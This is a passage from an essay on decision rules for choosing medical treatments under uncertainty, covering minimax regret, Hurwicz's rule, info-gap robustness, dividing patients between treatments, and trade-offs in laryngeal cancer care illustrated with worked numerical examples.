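|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable to B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Most favourable to A | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.35 |

The largest regret of A is U(B) − L(A) = 0.50, and the largest regret of B is U(A) − L(B) = 0.35. The doctor therefore gives B. (The 2026 paper by Manski misprints this condition, with the same inequality for both treatments. B is the choice when U(A) − L(B) is the smaller figure.)

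Rearranging the inequality shows that B has the smaller maximum regret exactly when L(B) + U(B) is greater than L(A) + U(A), so the doctor can compare the midpoints of the ranges, which are 0.575 for B and 0.50 for A. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives a similar result for treatment rules that depend on patients' characteristics, where the choice depends on whether the midpoint of the bounds is above a threshold set by the utilities. In the sore throat example, the midpoint of 0.1 and 0.6 is 0.35, which is above the treatment threshold of 0.25, so minimax regret favours antibiotics. Averaging the ends of the range looked arbitrary earlier because no evidence favoured the middle. Minimax regret justifies the same choice without assuming that the middle is likely, because it only balances the two possible mistakes.

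The shortcut depends on the assumption that any value of A can occur with any value of B. Suppose that B reaches 0.90 only among patients who would also do well on A, so that B can never lead by more than 0.30, while A could still lead by 0.35. The ranges are the same as before, but the largest regrets are now 0.30 for A and 0.35 for B, so the doctor should give A. Besides the two ranges, she may also need to know whether the treatments tend to do well or badly together.

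Regret in this sense is a measured loss of survival. A doctor who gives A and never learns that B would have saved more patients may feel no regret, but the loss is the same. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010) instead uses the feeling of regret to elicit decision-makers' preferences about treatment. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) suggests picturing measured regret as compensation. If a policymaker had to repay everyone who got the wrong treatment for their loss, the largest regret would be the most the policymaker could owe.

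Some statisticians interpret "first, do no harm" to mean that a death caused by a treatment should count more than a death caused by withholding it. In this example, minimax regret would favor A instead of B if the doctor gave losses caused by B more than 1.43 times the weight of losses caused by withholding it (0.50/0.35). Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, doubt that medical ethics requires such a weighting. When two treatments do equally well on average, doctors accept either as proper care, even if some patients who die on one would have lived on the other.

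*Have we been qualifying measurable residual disease correctly?* discusses tests for leukaemia cells that remain after treatment. It proposes that haematologists estimate the risk of relapse from a worst-case value of the test result, because a false negative could be so harmful, and it presents this as a minimax-regret approach. Its argument about false reassurance is persuasive, but a full regret calculation would also include the harm of treating patients who were never going to relapse.

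### Hurwicz's rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in which each option's score is a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. If w is the weight on the worst outcome, the scores are:

- A: 0.40w + 0.60(1 − w) = 0.60 − 0.20w
- B: 0.25w + 0.90(1 − w) = 0.90 − 0.65w

A scores higher only if 0.45w is greater than 0.30, so w must be above two-thirds. Setting w to 1 gives maximin, while setting it to one-half compares midpoints, which for these two treatments leads to the same choice as minimax regret.

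The weight is hard to set because it expresses how cautious a patient is, and few patients could put a figure on that. It is not a probability, so a weight of 0.7 does not mean that the worst case has a 70% chance of happening. But the doctor only needs to find out whether the patient cares more than twice as much about the worst outcome as about the best one.

A single outlying opinion can also determine the result. Suppose the maximum of 0.90 for B came from one expert and everyone else put it at 0.70. Without that expert, Hurwicz's rule selects A whenever w is above 0.40, and minimax regret switches to A (the largest regrets become 0.30 for A and 0.35 for B). Maximin still selects A because it does not use the upper bound. Anyone using a rule that depends on the best case should therefore check the source of the upper bound as carefully as that of the lower one.

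### Info-gap robustness

The ends of the ranges, treated so far as firm limits, are often only guesses, and survival could fall outside them. Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts instead from a best estimate and a minimum acceptable outcome. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB* (Ben-Haim, Dacso and Zetola, 2012) defines an option's robustness as the largest error in the model that would still leave the outcome acceptable. The decision-maker prefers the option that tolerates the larger error.

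The midpoints, 0.50 for A and 0.575 for B, can serve as the best estimates of survival. The possible error in each estimate is h times half the width of its range, which is 0.10 for A and 0.325 for B. Survival could therefore be as low as 0.50 − 0.10h with A and 0.575 − 0.325h with B. If the lowest acceptable survival is r, A is acceptable for h up to (0.50 − r)/0.10 and B for h up to (0.575 − r)/0.325.

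| Survival required | Error A tolerates | Error B tolerates | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.85 | A |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.54 | A |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.38 | A |
| 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.29 | B |
| 0.55 | None | 0.08 | B |

The two are equally robust when r is about 0.467. A tolerates more error below that level, and B tolerates more above it. Ben-Haim and colleagues call such a switch a preference reversal. Anyone who needs survival above 0.50 has to choose B, because A would miss that target even if its estimate were exactly right.

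The switching point is closely related to the one under Hurwicz's rule, where both treatments score 0.467 at a weight of two-thirds. With these estimates and error scales, requiring a lower survival rate has the same effect as putting more weight on the worst case. But a patient would probably find it easier to say "I would only accept this if at least 45% of people survived" than to choose a weight.

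Ben-Haim and colleagues applied the method to a model of tuberculosis in a population with HIV. Under a baseline programme, the model predicted that TB cases would fall from about 4.2% of the initial population to 2.1% over ten years. They then varied the rates of diagnosis, cure, relapse and HIV infection. In some configurations, a more aggressive programme had a better predicted outcome but could tolerate less error in the model.

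The main weakness of info-gap analysis is its reliance on a best estimate. If the doctor kept the same error scales but started B at 0.50 instead of 0.575, A would be more robust at every requirement below 0.50. Nothing in the evidence favoured 0.575. The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has long argued that info-gap analysis is unsuited to severe uncertainty because it searches around an estimate that may be badly wrong. He also argues that it is a version of maximin. Its defenders reply that it requires no knowledge of the true worst case. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* starts from an expert's judgement that a disease has a prevalence of about 0.15, which might be off by 30% or more. This is a reasonable use of the method because the expert has some grounds for the estimate.

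### Dividing patients between the treatments

A health service with many similar patients can do something that a doctor with one patient cannot: give A to some and B to others. Let d be the share who receive B. In the state most favourable to B, everyone on A loses 0.50, so the regret is 0.50(1 − d). In the state most favourable to A, everyone on B loses 0.35, so the regret is 0.35d. Increasing d lowers one figure and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

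0.50(1 − d) = 0.35d, which gives d = 0.50/0.85 ≈ 0.59.

The largest regret is then 0.35 × 0.59, or about 0.21. Among 1,000 patients, about 588 would get B, and at most about 206 more patients would die than under the best treatment. That number could reach 350 if everyone got B and 500 if everyone got A.

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the general formula for the share of patients who should receive B. It is the largest possible advantage of B over A, divided by the sum of that advantage and the largest possible advantage of A over B. The share depends on how the planner values survival across the group. It falls from 59% to 49% if each additional survivor counts for less when many already survive, which Manski represents with a logarithm. Maximin assigns every patient to A, because in its worst case A saves 40% and B saves 25%, so moving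 any patient to B lowers the number of survivors.

In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a disease called x-pox that infects a whole community and kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, the whole community either lives or dies. If it gives half of the people each treatment, exactly half survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy, which seems right. Someone who cares above all that the community continues to exist will divide it between the treatments, while someone who counts only expected deaths will be indifferent if they think the treatments are equally likely to work.

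The common objection to dividing patients is that it treats them unequally, since two patients with the same illness and the same prospects get different drugs, and one may die as a result. Manski answers that the policy treats patients equally before assignment, when everyone has the same chance of getting B, though not afterwards. Societies accept this kind of inequality in jury service and random tax audits. Medicine accepts it in randomised trials, which ethics committees allow when there is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Manski regards equipoise as essentially the same condition that justifies dividing patients.

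The comparison with trials is helpful but incomplete, because people in a trial have usually agreed to let chance decide, and they can decline and receive ordinary care. A health service that assigned treatments at random to all its patients would need similar consent, or at least a way to opt out. If many patients opted out in favour of the same drug, the service could not achieve the 59% share.

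A second reason to divide patients is that it produces evidence. If the results from the first group narrow B's range to between 0.50 and 0.80 while A's stays the same, B could be better by as much as 0.40 and worse by at most 0.10, so the share of the next group given B rises to 80%. Manski calls this adaptive diversification. Unlike an ordinary trial, it covers the whole patient population instead of a small group of volunteers. It also gives each group the division that minimizes that group's own largest regret, so nobody has to accept worse treatment for the sake of later patients. He suggests it might suit centralized systems such as the UK's National Health Service.

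None of this helps when the doctor is treating a single patient. The doctor could toss a weighted coin with a 59% chance of choosing B, and the patient's average loss in survival probability would then be at most 0.21 in either extreme state. But that is an average over the possible results of the toss. After the toss, the patient receives either A, with a possible loss of 0.50, or B, with a possible loss of 0.35, just as if the doctor had chosen without a coin. In a large group, some patients receive each treatment, so the group as a whole gets the intermediate result.

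Dosage is a partial exception, since one patient can take a middle dose. Cancer trials often compare the highest tolerable dose with no drug and test nothing in between. Manski assumes only that a drug's benefit and side effects never decrease as the dose rises. Suppose a patient's prospects score 0.50 without the drug, and the full dose adds 0.30 for its benefit and subtracts 0.10 for its side effects, giving 0.70. A half dose could then score anything from 0.40 (all of the side effects and none of the benefit) to 0.80 (all of the benefit and none of the side effects). A health service minimizing its largest regret would give the half dose to a quarter of its patients and the full dose to the rest. Manski also found cases in which a doctor with a single patient should choose a dose that the trial had never tested. This conflicts with the view that doctors should prescribe only what trials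 have studied, but it follows from assumptions that most clinicians would accept for most drugs.

### How the list of options changes the choice

Minimax regret has a defect that maximin lacks. Consider three treatments in two states, with outcomes scored from 0 to 10:

| Treatment | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret, A and B only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
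| B | 8 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 9 | Not available | 8 |

With only A and B on the list, the doctor chooses B. When C becomes available, she switches to A, because C raises the best possible outcome in state 2 from 5 to 9, and B's score of 3 now falls short of the best by 6 instead of 2. Most people would find it odd for a doctor to switch from B to A because of a treatment she doesn't choose. Maximin selects A in both cases.

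Removing an option can also change how a person ranks the remaining ones. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimizes regret is indifferent among three of her four possible actions. When one of the three is no longer available, she is no longer indifferent between the other two.

The minimax-regret rule can be manipulated. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that if an option is best in at least one state, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitably designed option. A company could in principle help its drug by getting a third treatment onto a guideline panel's list, even if nobody would prescribe that treatment. The paper also shows that any rule based on regrets has this problem unless it amounts to maximizing expected value under some set of probabilities.

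The rule can be partly defended, because an added option can switch the choice from one existing treatment to another only if it is strictly best in some state. Any other option leaves the regrets of the existing treatments unchanged, so it can change the choice only by being chosen itself. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes this weaker condition among the axioms that characterize a form of minimax regret. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that it protects the rule from decoys, inferior options that sellers add to make another product look attractive. If C is a real option that could have produced a 9, it is also arguably relevant to how badly B would do in state 2.

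That defence works only for treatments the patient could have. A liver transplant, for example, should be on the list only if a donor organ is likely to be available. The people deciding should agree on the list before anyone calculates the regrets, and then check whether removing any single option would change the recommendation. If it would, they should report that the recommendation depends on which options were listed.

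### Why a significance test is a poor treatment rule

Medicine already has a widely used rule for choosing between an old treatment and a new one. Researchers run a trial and test the hypothesis that the two do equally well. If the new treatment does better by a statistically significant margin, they recommend it. Otherwise, they keep the old one. By convention, the test has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and a 10–20% chance of missing a difference of the size the trial was designed to detect.

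Manski restates three objections that he and Tetenov made to this practice in 2016. The theory of testing gives no reason to choose those particular error rates, or for a doctor who cares about her patients to tolerate one mistake so much more readily than the other. The test also doesn't account for how much harm each mistake would do, and it is designed for two treatments, when doctors often have more to choose from.

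The expected regret of a rule is the probability that it leads to the wrong treatment multiplied by the loss when it does. Suppose the better treatment saves ten more patients in every hundred. If the old treatment is better, a conventional test with a 5% error rate has an expected regret of at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 lives per hundred patients. If the new treatment is better, a 20% chance of missing the difference gives an expected regret of 0.20 × 10 = 2 lives, at least four times as much. If the difference were only one patient in a hundred, the same 20% chance of error would give an expected regret of 0.2 lives.

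When a trial estimates the benefit without bias and its error is roughly normal, doctors can minimize the largest expected regret (the minimax-regret rule) by giving whichever treatment did better, however small its lead. In the lopinavir–ritonavir trial described earlier, mortality was lower with the drugs, but not by a statistically significant amount. A doctor who required statistical significance would therefore keep patients on standard care, whereas one who followed minimax regret and considered only deaths would give the drugs.

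Defenders of testing reply with some good reasons to require more evidence from a new drug. Side effects and costs may not show up in the main outcome, doctors know the old treatment's rare harms from long use, and companies have an incentive to run many small trials and publicise the ones that succeed by chance. But how much more evidence to require should depend on the size of those costs and risks, and a fixed 5% error rate takes no account of them.

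### When a trial leaves a range

Actual decisions usually combine both problems, because the trial is small and even a very large one would leave a range of possible outcomes. Suppose a trial finds that B saves four more patients per hundred than A, with a standard error of two. The doctor's patients are older than those in the trial, and she thinks the benefit for them could differ from the trial's by up to k per hundred in either direction.

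Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, derives the exact minimax-regret rule for a broad class of such problems. If k is small compared with the standard error, the rule never randomizes, and the doctor gives all her patients B because it did better. If k is large, the rule divides patients between the treatments. In the simple case here, k is large enough for this when it exceeds about 1.25 standard errors, or 2.5 patients per hundred. With k at 10, the benefit of B for her patients could range from −6 to +14. Ignoring sampling error, the formula for dividing patients would give B to 14/(14 + 6), or 70%, of them.

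Montiel Olea and colleagues show that once k is above that line, infinitely many rules have the same, smallest possible maximum regret. These rules can lead to quite different treatment decisions from the same data, so two hospitals could both follow minimax regret correctly and give B to different shares of their patients. They also prove that no rule for responding to the data dominates any other in this setting, so dominance cannot exclude even the rule "give B only if the trial favours A". They suggest using the rule that divides patients between A and B least often. In one of their examples, that rule divides them only when the estimated range includes both benefit and harm. If k were 3, the estimated range would be +1 to +7, and every patient would get B.

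Some later work tries to make such rules easier to use. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) computes approximate solutions that give B to everyone if the estimated benefit is above a cut-off and to nobody otherwise. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) develops approximations for cases where exact answers are hard to find, including ones where some recorded outcomes are wrong.

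Two rules can have the same average regret even though one occasionally leads to large losses. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2023) therefore squares the regret before averaging it, which penalizes large losses more heavily. Under this criterion, the best rule always divides patients between the treatments, even when k is zero. If k is zero and B's lead equals one standard error, about 92% of patients get B. As k grows, that share moves towards half.

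Nobody has shown that patients do better in hospitals that use these methods. Opocher adds two cautions. A minimax-regret guarantee describes a procedure's average performance over many possible trials, so it does not ensure that the recommendation from the one trial that took place is a good one. The worst cases behind the guarantee are also sometimes implausible, and a rule that protects against them may perform much worse in the cases likely to arise.

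### Matching the rule to the situation

The choice of rule matters less often than the example suggests. If A's range were 0.20 to 0.50, it would still overlap with B's range of 0.25 to 0.90, so neither treatment would dominate. But maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule at any weight would all favour B, and so would info-gap robustness unless the patient would accept survival below about 16%. A doctor can check in a few minutes whether the rules agree, and if they do, there is no need to choose between them.

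When the rules disagree, maximin is most useful for a patient who could bear the worst outcome in A's range but for whom the worst in B's would be a disaster. It also has an advantage when the only source for B's upper bound is B's manufacturer. It is a bad rule when the two lower bounds are nearly the same or the standard treatment is close to hopeless, because following it then means giving up a large possible gain to avoid a trivial loss.

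Minimax regret suits a guideline panel or health service that has no reason to favour the older treatment, trusts both ends of each treatment's range of outcomes, and can fix the list of options in advance. If the service can also assign similar patients to different treatments and record the results, as it might in an epidemic with two untested drugs, dividing patients between the treatments reduces the largest regret further. The case for using the rule is weaker for an individual patient, but it is still reasonable if she would mind missing a cure as much as being harmed by a treatment.

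Hurwicz's rule and info-gap robustness both depend on the patient's preferences, so they are more useful for individual treatment decisions than in a guideline. Hurwicz's rule is appropriate when the bounds are firm and the patient can say roughly how cautious she is. Info-gap robustness is appropriate when the bounds are uncertain but there is a best estimate with some evidence behind it and the patient has a definite minimum outcome she would accept.

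No rule can make up for an uninformative range. For a treatment that nobody has received, the defensible bounds on the probability of survival may run from 0 to 1. If the probability of survival with standard care is known to be s, maximin selects standard care for any s above zero. Minimax regret selects the new treatment whenever s is below one-half, because the largest regrets are 1 − s for standard care and s for the new treatment. Both choices depend only on how well standard care works. About half of babies who fall ill with KJ's disease as newborns die in early infancy, so the two options nearly tie under minimax regret. KJ had already survived for several months, so his s was probably higher, which would have favoured standard care under this rule. But the calculation counts only survival, and his parents also had to consider what kind of life he would have with each treatment.

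## Choosing when outcomes cannot be scored

The rules in the last section compared survival rates, which are already numbers. Many decisions also involve outcomes that are hard to put on the same scale as survival. Choosing a treatment for advanced cancer of the larynx (voice box) is a well-studied example. Total laryngectomy removes the larynx, so the patient breathes through an opening in the neck and loses their natural voice, though many learn to speak with a small valve or an electronic device. Chemoradiotherapy, which combines chemotherapy with radiation, leaves the larynx in place but may fail to destroy the cancer.

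The evidence on survival is conflicting. At one hospital, Woody, Adelstein and colleagues (2023) compared 118 patients who had the operation first with 119 whose treatment preserved the larynx, and found similar overall survival. Among patients with stage T3, an advanced stage, those who kept the larynx had worse disease-free survival. The study was not randomised, and records from elsewhere have favoured surgery. Even with exact survival figures, each patient would still have to weigh living longer against keeping their voice.

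### Why an outcome may have no score

Philosophers often call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a test for this that uses small improvements, as in the earlier case of the slightly safer antibiotic. Suppose a patient is undecided between laryngectomy and chemoradiotherapy. If an extra month of life after surgery leaves him just as undecided, the two were not equally good for him.

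His indecision has several possible explanations. He may not know enough about the two outcomes. The philosopher John Broome thinks "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, so it can be indeterminate which treatment is better. Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that the options in a hard choice are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. In the larynx case, her argument is that if the result of surgery were made worse in tiny steps, it would eventually be plainly worse than chemoradiotherapy. It seems implausible that one tiny step could make two incomparable outcomes comparable, so they must have been comparable from the beginning. Critics dispute this reasoning.

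Doctors need to know whether more information would help a patient decide. *Decisional Conflict in Patients with Advanced Laryngeal Carcinoma* (2024) found that most of these patients felt highly conflicted about the decision and that they knew little about aspects of the treatment. Lack of knowledge therefore probably explains some of their difficulty, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because a patient can understand both treatments well and still have no settled view of how much time they would give up to keep their speech.

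A second problem is that patients must score outcomes they have never experienced. In *Treatment Priorities in Patients With a History of Laryngeal Cancer*, Upton, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had finished treatment more than six months earlier and had no sign of recurrence. They used conjoint analysis, which infers how much each feature of an outcome matters from people's choices between whole outcomes. Omnicuris, an education site for doctors, reports the weights for the 151 patients: 25.7% for swallowing, 21.5% for lifespan, 14.0% for cure and only 9.2% for voice. Lifespan and cure together outweighed swallowing, at 35.5%. Patients who had needed surgery after chemoradiotherapy failed gave cure more weight than other patients did.

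*Assessment of Patient Expectations and Preferences Following OPHL* used a different questionnaire and got a different result. Of its 71 participants, who had all lost part of the larynx, 98.6% picked being cured as a priority and 83.1% picked living as long as possible. The two results are compatible, since someone can name cure as a priority and still choose between treatments mainly by how well they would be able to swallow. A feature's weight in conjoint analysis also depends on how widely the researchers vary it. Both studies surveyed survivors. Upton, Reddy and colleagues, in *Laryngeal cancer treatment decision making*, instead used conjoint analysis with members of the public, who had to imagine the outcomes, as a newly diagnosed patient must.

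Nobody can score an outcome they have not thought of. For decades, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers found that it could cause a rare cancer in the women's daughters. *Risk, uncertainty and ignorance in medicine* (2001) holds that such ignorance occasionally affects even a routine examination for heart disease. It argues that uncertainty and ignorance undermine the usual decision-theoretic case for preventive treatment, and that doctors should rely on the patient's well-considered reasons. This conclusion seems too strong for drugs tested in large, long trials. Such trials can count deaths from every cause, including causes nobody thought of, although they still miss harms that appear after the trial ends or in the next generation.

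### What each rule needs

Decision rules differ in how much they require of a score. Take a simplified version of the choice, in which surgery always cures the cancer and chemoradiotherapy sometimes does:

| Option | Chemoradiotherapy would work | Only surgery would work |
|---|---|---|
| Laryngectomy | Alive without natural voice | Alive without natural voice |
| Chemoradiotherapy | Alive with natural voice | Death from the cancer |

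Most people would rank life with a natural voice first, life without one second, and death last. Maximin requires only this ranking. The worst result of surgery is life without a natural voice, and the worst result of chemoradiotherapy is death, so maximin selects surgery.

To use minimax regret, a patient has to judge how much better one outcome is than another, as well as rank them. Suppose death scores 0, life with a voice scores 1, and life without a voice scores u. The largest regret is 1 − u for surgery and u for chemoradiotherapy, so the rule selects surgery if u is above 0.5 and chemoradiotherapy if it is below. Two patients who score life without a voice at 0.4 and 0.6 rank the outcomes identically, but under this rule the first should choose chemoradiotherapy and the second surgery. Expected utility requires a probability as well as u. If there is a 30% chance that only surgery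 would work, surgery is the better choice when u is above 0.7.

Dominance needs the least information about how good the outcomes are, because it compares them only within each column. It can also work without a common scale for different concerns. If a new form of radiotherapy let patients live as long and speak as well as the old one did, but swallow better, it would be the better choice however they weighed survival, speech and swallowing.

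Patients' answers show how often a score is available. *Perception of survival/laryngeal preservation trade-off in advanced T-stage laryngeal cancer* (2023) reviewed eight studies covering 1,052 people, including patients, health professionals and healthy volunteers. In one study, 28.2% could not choose between the options. In four studies, between 22% and 80% refused to risk any survival to keep the larynx. The rest would accept a loss of disease-free survival ranging from 5% to 100%, with a median of 30%. Someone who would give up 30% of his chance of survival to keep his larynx sets u at about 0.7. Someone who would give up all of it considers life without a larynx no better than death, and for him chemoradiotherapy dominates surgery.

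### Minimum standards

A patient who cannot say how much he values speech may still know what he could not accept. He can then satisfice, which means choosing an option that is good enough without looking for the best. He names the concerns that matter and sets the lowest acceptable level for each. He might say he must be able to eat with his family, live at home, and make himself understood by some means. The doctor then checks whether each treatment would meet those standards in each state of the world. Info-gap analysis is similar but uses a single numerical requirement.

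If more than one treatment passes, the patient may take any of them. He can then end up choosing one that barely meets every standard over one that meets them all comfortably, so the doctor should first remove any option that another dominates. If no treatment passes in every state, the patient has to say which standard he would relax, or in which states he could accept missing a standard.

Some philosophers see satisficing only as a way to save effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that others think contentment with a moderate amount of a good can be a virtue in itself. The patient does not have to settle that dispute, because when he cannot compare two acceptable outcomes, he has no best one to aim for. The economist Amartya Sen requires only that he choose something that is not worse than any alternative, which is a weaker requirement than choosing the best and allows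 either outcome.

A known difficulty with that permission is that a series of allowed choices can leave someone worse off. Suppose a patient turns down surgery for chemoradiotherapy and later changes his mind. *Investigating Quality of Life and Decision Regret in Patients Undergoing Laryngectomy* describes how radiation often leaves scarred tissue that heals poorly, which makes a later operation harder. The patient could end up with a worse version of the operation he had declined, even though neither choice looked wrong when he made it. Broome answers that by choosing chemoradiotherapy over the original operation, the patient also decided against any worse one, so he should keep to chemoradiotherapy unless he now rejects his earlier choice. If the cancer recurs, the case is different because his options have changed.

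A more common complaint about standards is that people can set them to get the answer they want. A surgeon who favours laryngectomy can propose "no avoidable risk of recurrence" as the minimum, and a colleague who favours radiation can propose "normal speech". Manski describes analysts doing the same in research when they choose assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion. People can manipulate scores too, and a bad standard is arguably easier to notice than a bad weight, because a family can argue with "normal speech" more readily than with a weight of 0.7. The best protection is for the patient to set the standards before he hears which treatment each one would exclude. The doctor can then vary them a little and tell him if the choice changes.

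### Putting one concern above all others

The people who refused to risk any survival gave it lexical priority, which means comparing treatments on survival first and considering the voice only to break a tie. The term comes from the way dictionaries order words, by the first letter and then by the second. The philosopher James Griffin calls this relation trumping, where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another.

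The method does not require deciding how much survival to trade for other benefits, but taken literally it would have a patient give up his voice for one more day of life. Few people live that way, since nearly everyone accepts some small danger for pleasure or convenience. Estimates are also seldom precise enough to show which treatment offers the best survival.

Treating small differences as ties is one possible repair, but it can make preferences circular. Suppose three treatments have survival rates of 50%, 52% and 54%, each increase in survival comes with a worse voice, and the patient ignores survival differences of less than three percentage points. He prefers the 50% treatment to the 52% one because it leaves him with a better voice, and the 52% treatment to the 54% one for the same reason. But he prefers the 54% treatment to the 50% one because a difference of four points is too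 large to ignore.

A better version would use Griffin's weaker relation, discontinuity. Survival comes first until there is enough of it, and after that the choice depends on the voice. This avoids the circle as long as "enough" is a fixed level, such as living to see a child finish school. It is also probably closer to what many patients mean when they say survival comes first.

### Hypothetical retrospection

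None of these methods says much about how to reason when each option could end badly. Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, proposed that people making a moral decision imagine looking back on it from the futures it might lead to. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each option, search for the futures in which the choice would be hardest to defend.
2. From each of those futures, judge the choice by the values the decision-maker holds today and the information available at the time of choosing.
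3. Choose an option that is acceptable from every viewpoint. If there is none, choose the option whose worst judgement is least severe.

In Hansson's notation, f(a, v) is the degree to which option a violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint v. The last step selects the option whose highest f across all viewpoints is lowest. This rule resembles minimax regret but does not count facts that nobody knew against the choice. If a patient declines an untested drug that turns out to be a cure, his regret is large, but he may not have violated any moral requirement in Hansson's sense. He can also defend his choice by citing possible outcomes that did not happen, as a factory owner can defend buying a fire alarm that never went off.

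Viewpoints should be equally well informed. A month after treatment, the surgical patient already knows that he has lost his voice, while the other patient does not yet know whether the radiation worked. Setting both viewpoints three years ahead makes the comparison fairer. For a man choosing between the two treatments, the hardest futures might be these:

| Three years later | Hardest question about the choice | What to do before choosing |
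|---|---|---|
| Surgery cured him, but he rarely speaks or goes out | Did he understand what life without a larynx would be like? | Introduce him to people who have had the operation; plan speech therapy |
| Surgery took his voice and the cancer came back | Could the team have known that it had already spread? | Look for spread first |
| The cancer came back after chemoradiotherapy, and the later operation healed badly | Did the team find the recurrence as early as it could? | Agree on follow-up visits and a plan for surgery |
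| Chemoradiotherapy cured him, but he cannot swallow properly | Did anyone tell him that a preserved larynx may work badly? | Test how well it works now and explain the danger |

If the team does everything in the last column, he could defend either treatment in all four futures, because the survival evidence conflicted when he chose and he understood what he might lose. Both treatments are then permissible, and he can follow his own feelings about speech. But if he lives far from the hospital and says he will not come back for check-ups, the team would have to admit, in the future where the cancer returns after chemoradiotherapy, that it had expected to find a recurrence too late. Chemoradiotherapy then fails this test and surgery passes, even though nobody has scored the value of a voice.

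Probabilities can still be part of the argument. Hansson imagines a doctor with two drugs, for which experts estimate cure rates of 70% and 80%. If the doctor gave the drug with the lower estimate and it failed, she would have no good justification if the estimates were well founded and fit the patient, but she would have one if they were shaky. Hansson concludes more generally that uncertainty about the facts usually widens the range of morally acceptable choices.

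Hansson argues that imagining hindsight makes people take the outcomes more seriously, which answers a possible objection that the exercise adds nothing because it uses only the values and information the person already has. The larynx table supports him to some extent, because most of its benefit comes from the last column, which people can use to improve the options before choosing. But he had no data from people using the method. Imagining a death vividly could also lead people to neglect a more likely but less dramatic loss, and the method's only safeguard against this is the instruction to remember the other futures.

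Every option may also prove unacceptable in retrospect. If the man will miss his check-ups and would also find life without a voice intolerable, both treatments fail. Hansson accepts that such dilemmas exist, and in his last step the man chooses the less unacceptable option. To do that, the man must rank a late-detected recurrence against an unbearable life, which may be the comparison he could not make at the start. If so, he has still learned from the method what would help most, which might be transport to his check-ups.

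### Preparing for surprise

Retrospection covers only futures that someone has imagined. Harms that nobody has imagined are hard to argue about, because anyone can say that a treatment might cause one, and it might equally do some unexpected good. Andreoletti and colleagues cite tests that Hansson proposed in 1996 for managing such uncertainty, including whether the uncertainty is asymmetric, whether the action's effects are limited in space and time, and whether the action interferes with a complex system in balance. Unknown harms are a stronger objection to editing an embryo than to editing a patient's liver cells, because only the embryo edit can pass to later generations.

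The psychologist Michael Smithson and Yakov Ben-Haim offer more practical advice in *Reasoned Decision Making Without Math?* (2015). Their guidelines are for problems too uncertain and complicated for a realistic mathematical model. Since nobody can then calculate how much error an option tolerates, they use its adaptability as a substitute:

- Prepare for more surprises than intuition suggests.
- Keep enough options to avoid settling on one too early.
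- Give priority to outcomes that people can steer and whose consequences they can observe.
- Avoid sunk costs, exhausted resources and courses that are expensive to leave.

They illustrate the guidelines with the medical management of SARS in Vietnam. In February 2003, a businessman from Hong Kong entered the Hanoi French Hospital with severe pneumonia. Carlo Urbani, a World Health Organization doctor in the city, suspected a new disease. Nobody knew its cause or how deadly it was, no test or proven treatment existed, and hospital staff soon began to fall ill. The hospital isolated its patients and closed to new ones, and health workers traced the patients' contacts. Vietnam had 63 cases and five deaths. Urbani caught the disease and died in March. At the end of April, Vietnam became the first affected country to contain the outbreak.

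The response fits the guidelines well. Isolation works against most infections that pass from person to person, so doctors could begin before anyone had identified the virus. They could watch for new cases among contacts and tighten or relax the measures accordingly, and a closed hospital could reopen. But the response is weak evidence for the guidelines, because it is a single success, chosen in hindsight, and the people involved were not following them. Being able to reverse a measure also helps only if people can tell when to reverse it. Toronto used many of the same measures that year and had a second wave after relaxing its precautions in May.

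Keeping options open can add risk in cancer treatment too. Surgery remains possible after chemoradiotherapy, but the later operation is riskier. The review of trade-off studies suggests considering a course of chemotherapy before either treatment, to give the patient time for an informed choice. Waiting without treatment would also keep both options open, but only until the tumour grew enough to rule one out. Anyone who prefers reversible steps should therefore consider which options inaction could permanently remove. KJ's doctors could not undo an edit to his DNA, but they started with a low dose.

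### What words can hide

Manski thinks that qualitative discussion cannot evaluate trade-offs rigorously. His example is the choice between monitoring a patient at risk of illness and treating the patient aggressively. People can agree that aggressive treatment prevents more illness and causes more side effects without knowing which option to choose, because the answer depends on how large the two effects are.

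The larynx studies illustrate his point. On average, people required a survival gain of two to three years before they would prefer laryngectomy to chemoradiotherapy, but their answers ranged from six months to five years. Two patients could both say "my voice matters more to me than a bit of extra time" and mean amounts of time that differ tenfold. Their doctor might not notice the difference, and might assume an amount of her own. Cancer Research UK's *how people with cancer of the larynx make decisions about treatment* describes interviews with 49 patients and 73 health professionals, who sometimes disagreed about what was important.

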